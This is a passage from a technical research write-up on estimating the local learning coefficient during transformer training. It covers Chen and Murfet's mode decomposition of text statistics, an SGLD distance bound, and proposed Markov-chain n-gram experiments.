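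The learning rate could also have contributed to the fall in the estimated LLC. It rose until step 250,000, halfway through training and within LR4, and then decreased. Lau and colleagues found lower LLC estimates at higher learning rates in an image classifier. Training with a constant rate would show how much of the fall remains. The language model was trained at a constant rate, so this explanation cannot apply to LM3.

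The behaviour of Carroll and colleagues' transformers does not explain the fall in the regression transformer's LLC either. Their transformers became more complex when they moved to a memorised set of rules late in training, whereas the regression transformer had no fixed set to memorise.

### From the statistics of text to the LLC

The derived results on in-context n-grams are little help in explaining LM2, which concerns patterns in the training text as a whole. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) offers a way to connect such patterns to the LLC.

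They arrange the probabilities of the text in a matrix, with a column for each context x of k tokens and a row for each continuation y of l tokens. Singular value decomposition, weighted by how common each context is, splits this matrix into a sum of simpler patterns called modes. Each mode links a group of contexts to a group of continuations, and its strength is called its singular value.

In the simplest case, y always follows x and never follows anything else. This pair is a mode, and its strength is the square root of the frequency of x. The strength is 0.1 if x makes up 1% of contexts, and 0.01 if x makes up 0.01%.

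Chen and Murfet also calculated modes from the Pile. In one, "to" follows two-token contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected". In another, a closing bracket follows contexts that contain an opening one. They left out the weighting by frequency, so the results show what kinds of pattern the modes represent, but not how strong each mode would be under the full definition.

Such modes resemble the memorised n-grams of LM2. They may also explain why LM2 comes after LM1. A two-token context can't be more common than its last token, so patterns that need longer contexts will tend to be weaker. If a transformer learned the strongest modes first, as deep linear networks do, it would learn most bigrams before most longer n-grams. This explanation is a conjecture. Chen and Murfet note that modes for longer contexts often seem to descend from modes for shorter ones, but they leave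 the study of this hierarchy to future work.

Their main result concerns the sampler that estimates the LLC. They find the probability distribution closest to the original that uses only the stronger modes, and call it the effective true distribution. It corresponds to the reduced target in the linear network. A model that has learned only the stronger modes may be far from a minimum of the real loss but close to a minimum of the loss on this distribution.

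Chen and Murfet then compare two SGLD chains that receive the same injected noise, one with data from the original distribution and one with data from the effective distribution. Suppose the gradients of the two losses differ by less than A wherever the chains go, and the loss has a curvature of at most M in every direction. With large enough batches, the distance between the chains then stays, with high probability, below about

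$$\frac{n\beta A}{\gamma - n\beta M}$$

If A is small, the sampler can hardly distinguish the two distributions, and the estimate describes the effective one.

The bound holds only if nβM is smaller than γ. With the language model's settings, this means the curvature must be below 4.6 throughout the sampled region. Below that same threshold, the penalty influences the samples more than the loss does, so the guarantee applies where the estimate is furthest from the theoretical LLC.

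The assumption about A is also hard to check. Chen and Murfet defend it by arguing that a model can barely start to learn fine distinctions before it has learned coarse ones. This is plausible for very rare patterns but less so for common n-grams at step 900, because the model learns them in the next stage, when its loss falls by 1.22 nats.

They describe the inverse temperature as setting the resolution of the measurement. The product model shows how this could work. At the saddle point, a pattern the model has not yet learned strongly affects the samples once its strength approaches γ/(nβ). This threshold is 4.6 for the language model's settings and 0.2 for the regression transformer's. Estimating the LLC of one checkpoint at a range of temperatures and penalties could show which unlearned patterns barely affect the estimate.

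Predicting the language model's stages would also require the LLC of a transformer on each effective distribution, because the theorem shows when two estimates should be close but does not give their value.

### A test on Markov chains

Estimating the LLC while a transformer learns in-context n-grams would give a more direct comparison, because the intermediate solutions of this task are known. The simulation by Varre and colleagues would be a good starting point. It is small and takes only about 16,000 training steps, so researchers could run long sampling chains at many checkpoints and repeat the training with many seeds.

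If flat points in the LLC curve mark intermediate solutions, they should occur while the loss is on a plateau and the predictions match a shorter n-gram estimator, and the estimated LLC should rise between these points. However, the regression transformer shows that a fall in loss can automatically raise the estimate. To check for this, the researchers would need to report the loss of the sampled weights separately and repeat the estimates at lower temperatures, where the samples stay closer to the checkpoint.

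The task also allows a practical solution to the saddle-point problem. While a model trained on trigrams is at the bigram plateau, the researchers could estimate its LLC on new sequences that follow bigram rules. The bigram solution is close to the best possible on those sequences, so the estimate would come much closer to meeting the theory's conditions. Repeating this for each shorter n-gram would give a series of LLC values to compare with the curve from ordinary training.

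When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains in which unigram counts carry no information, the long unigram plateau disappeared. These chains provide a control, because an LLC boundary that marks the unigram solution should disappear on them too. A boundary that remained would have to reflect something else, such as the growth of the weights.

None of these runs would include a counterpart to LM2. To produce one, the data would need fixed n-grams that recur in every sequence as well as rules that change between sequences. The task of Bietti and colleagues has both, but its fixed patterns would need to be longer. Varying how often the fixed patterns occur would show whether a transformer always memorises them before it forms an induction circuit, or whether the order in the language model depends on the statistics of its training text.
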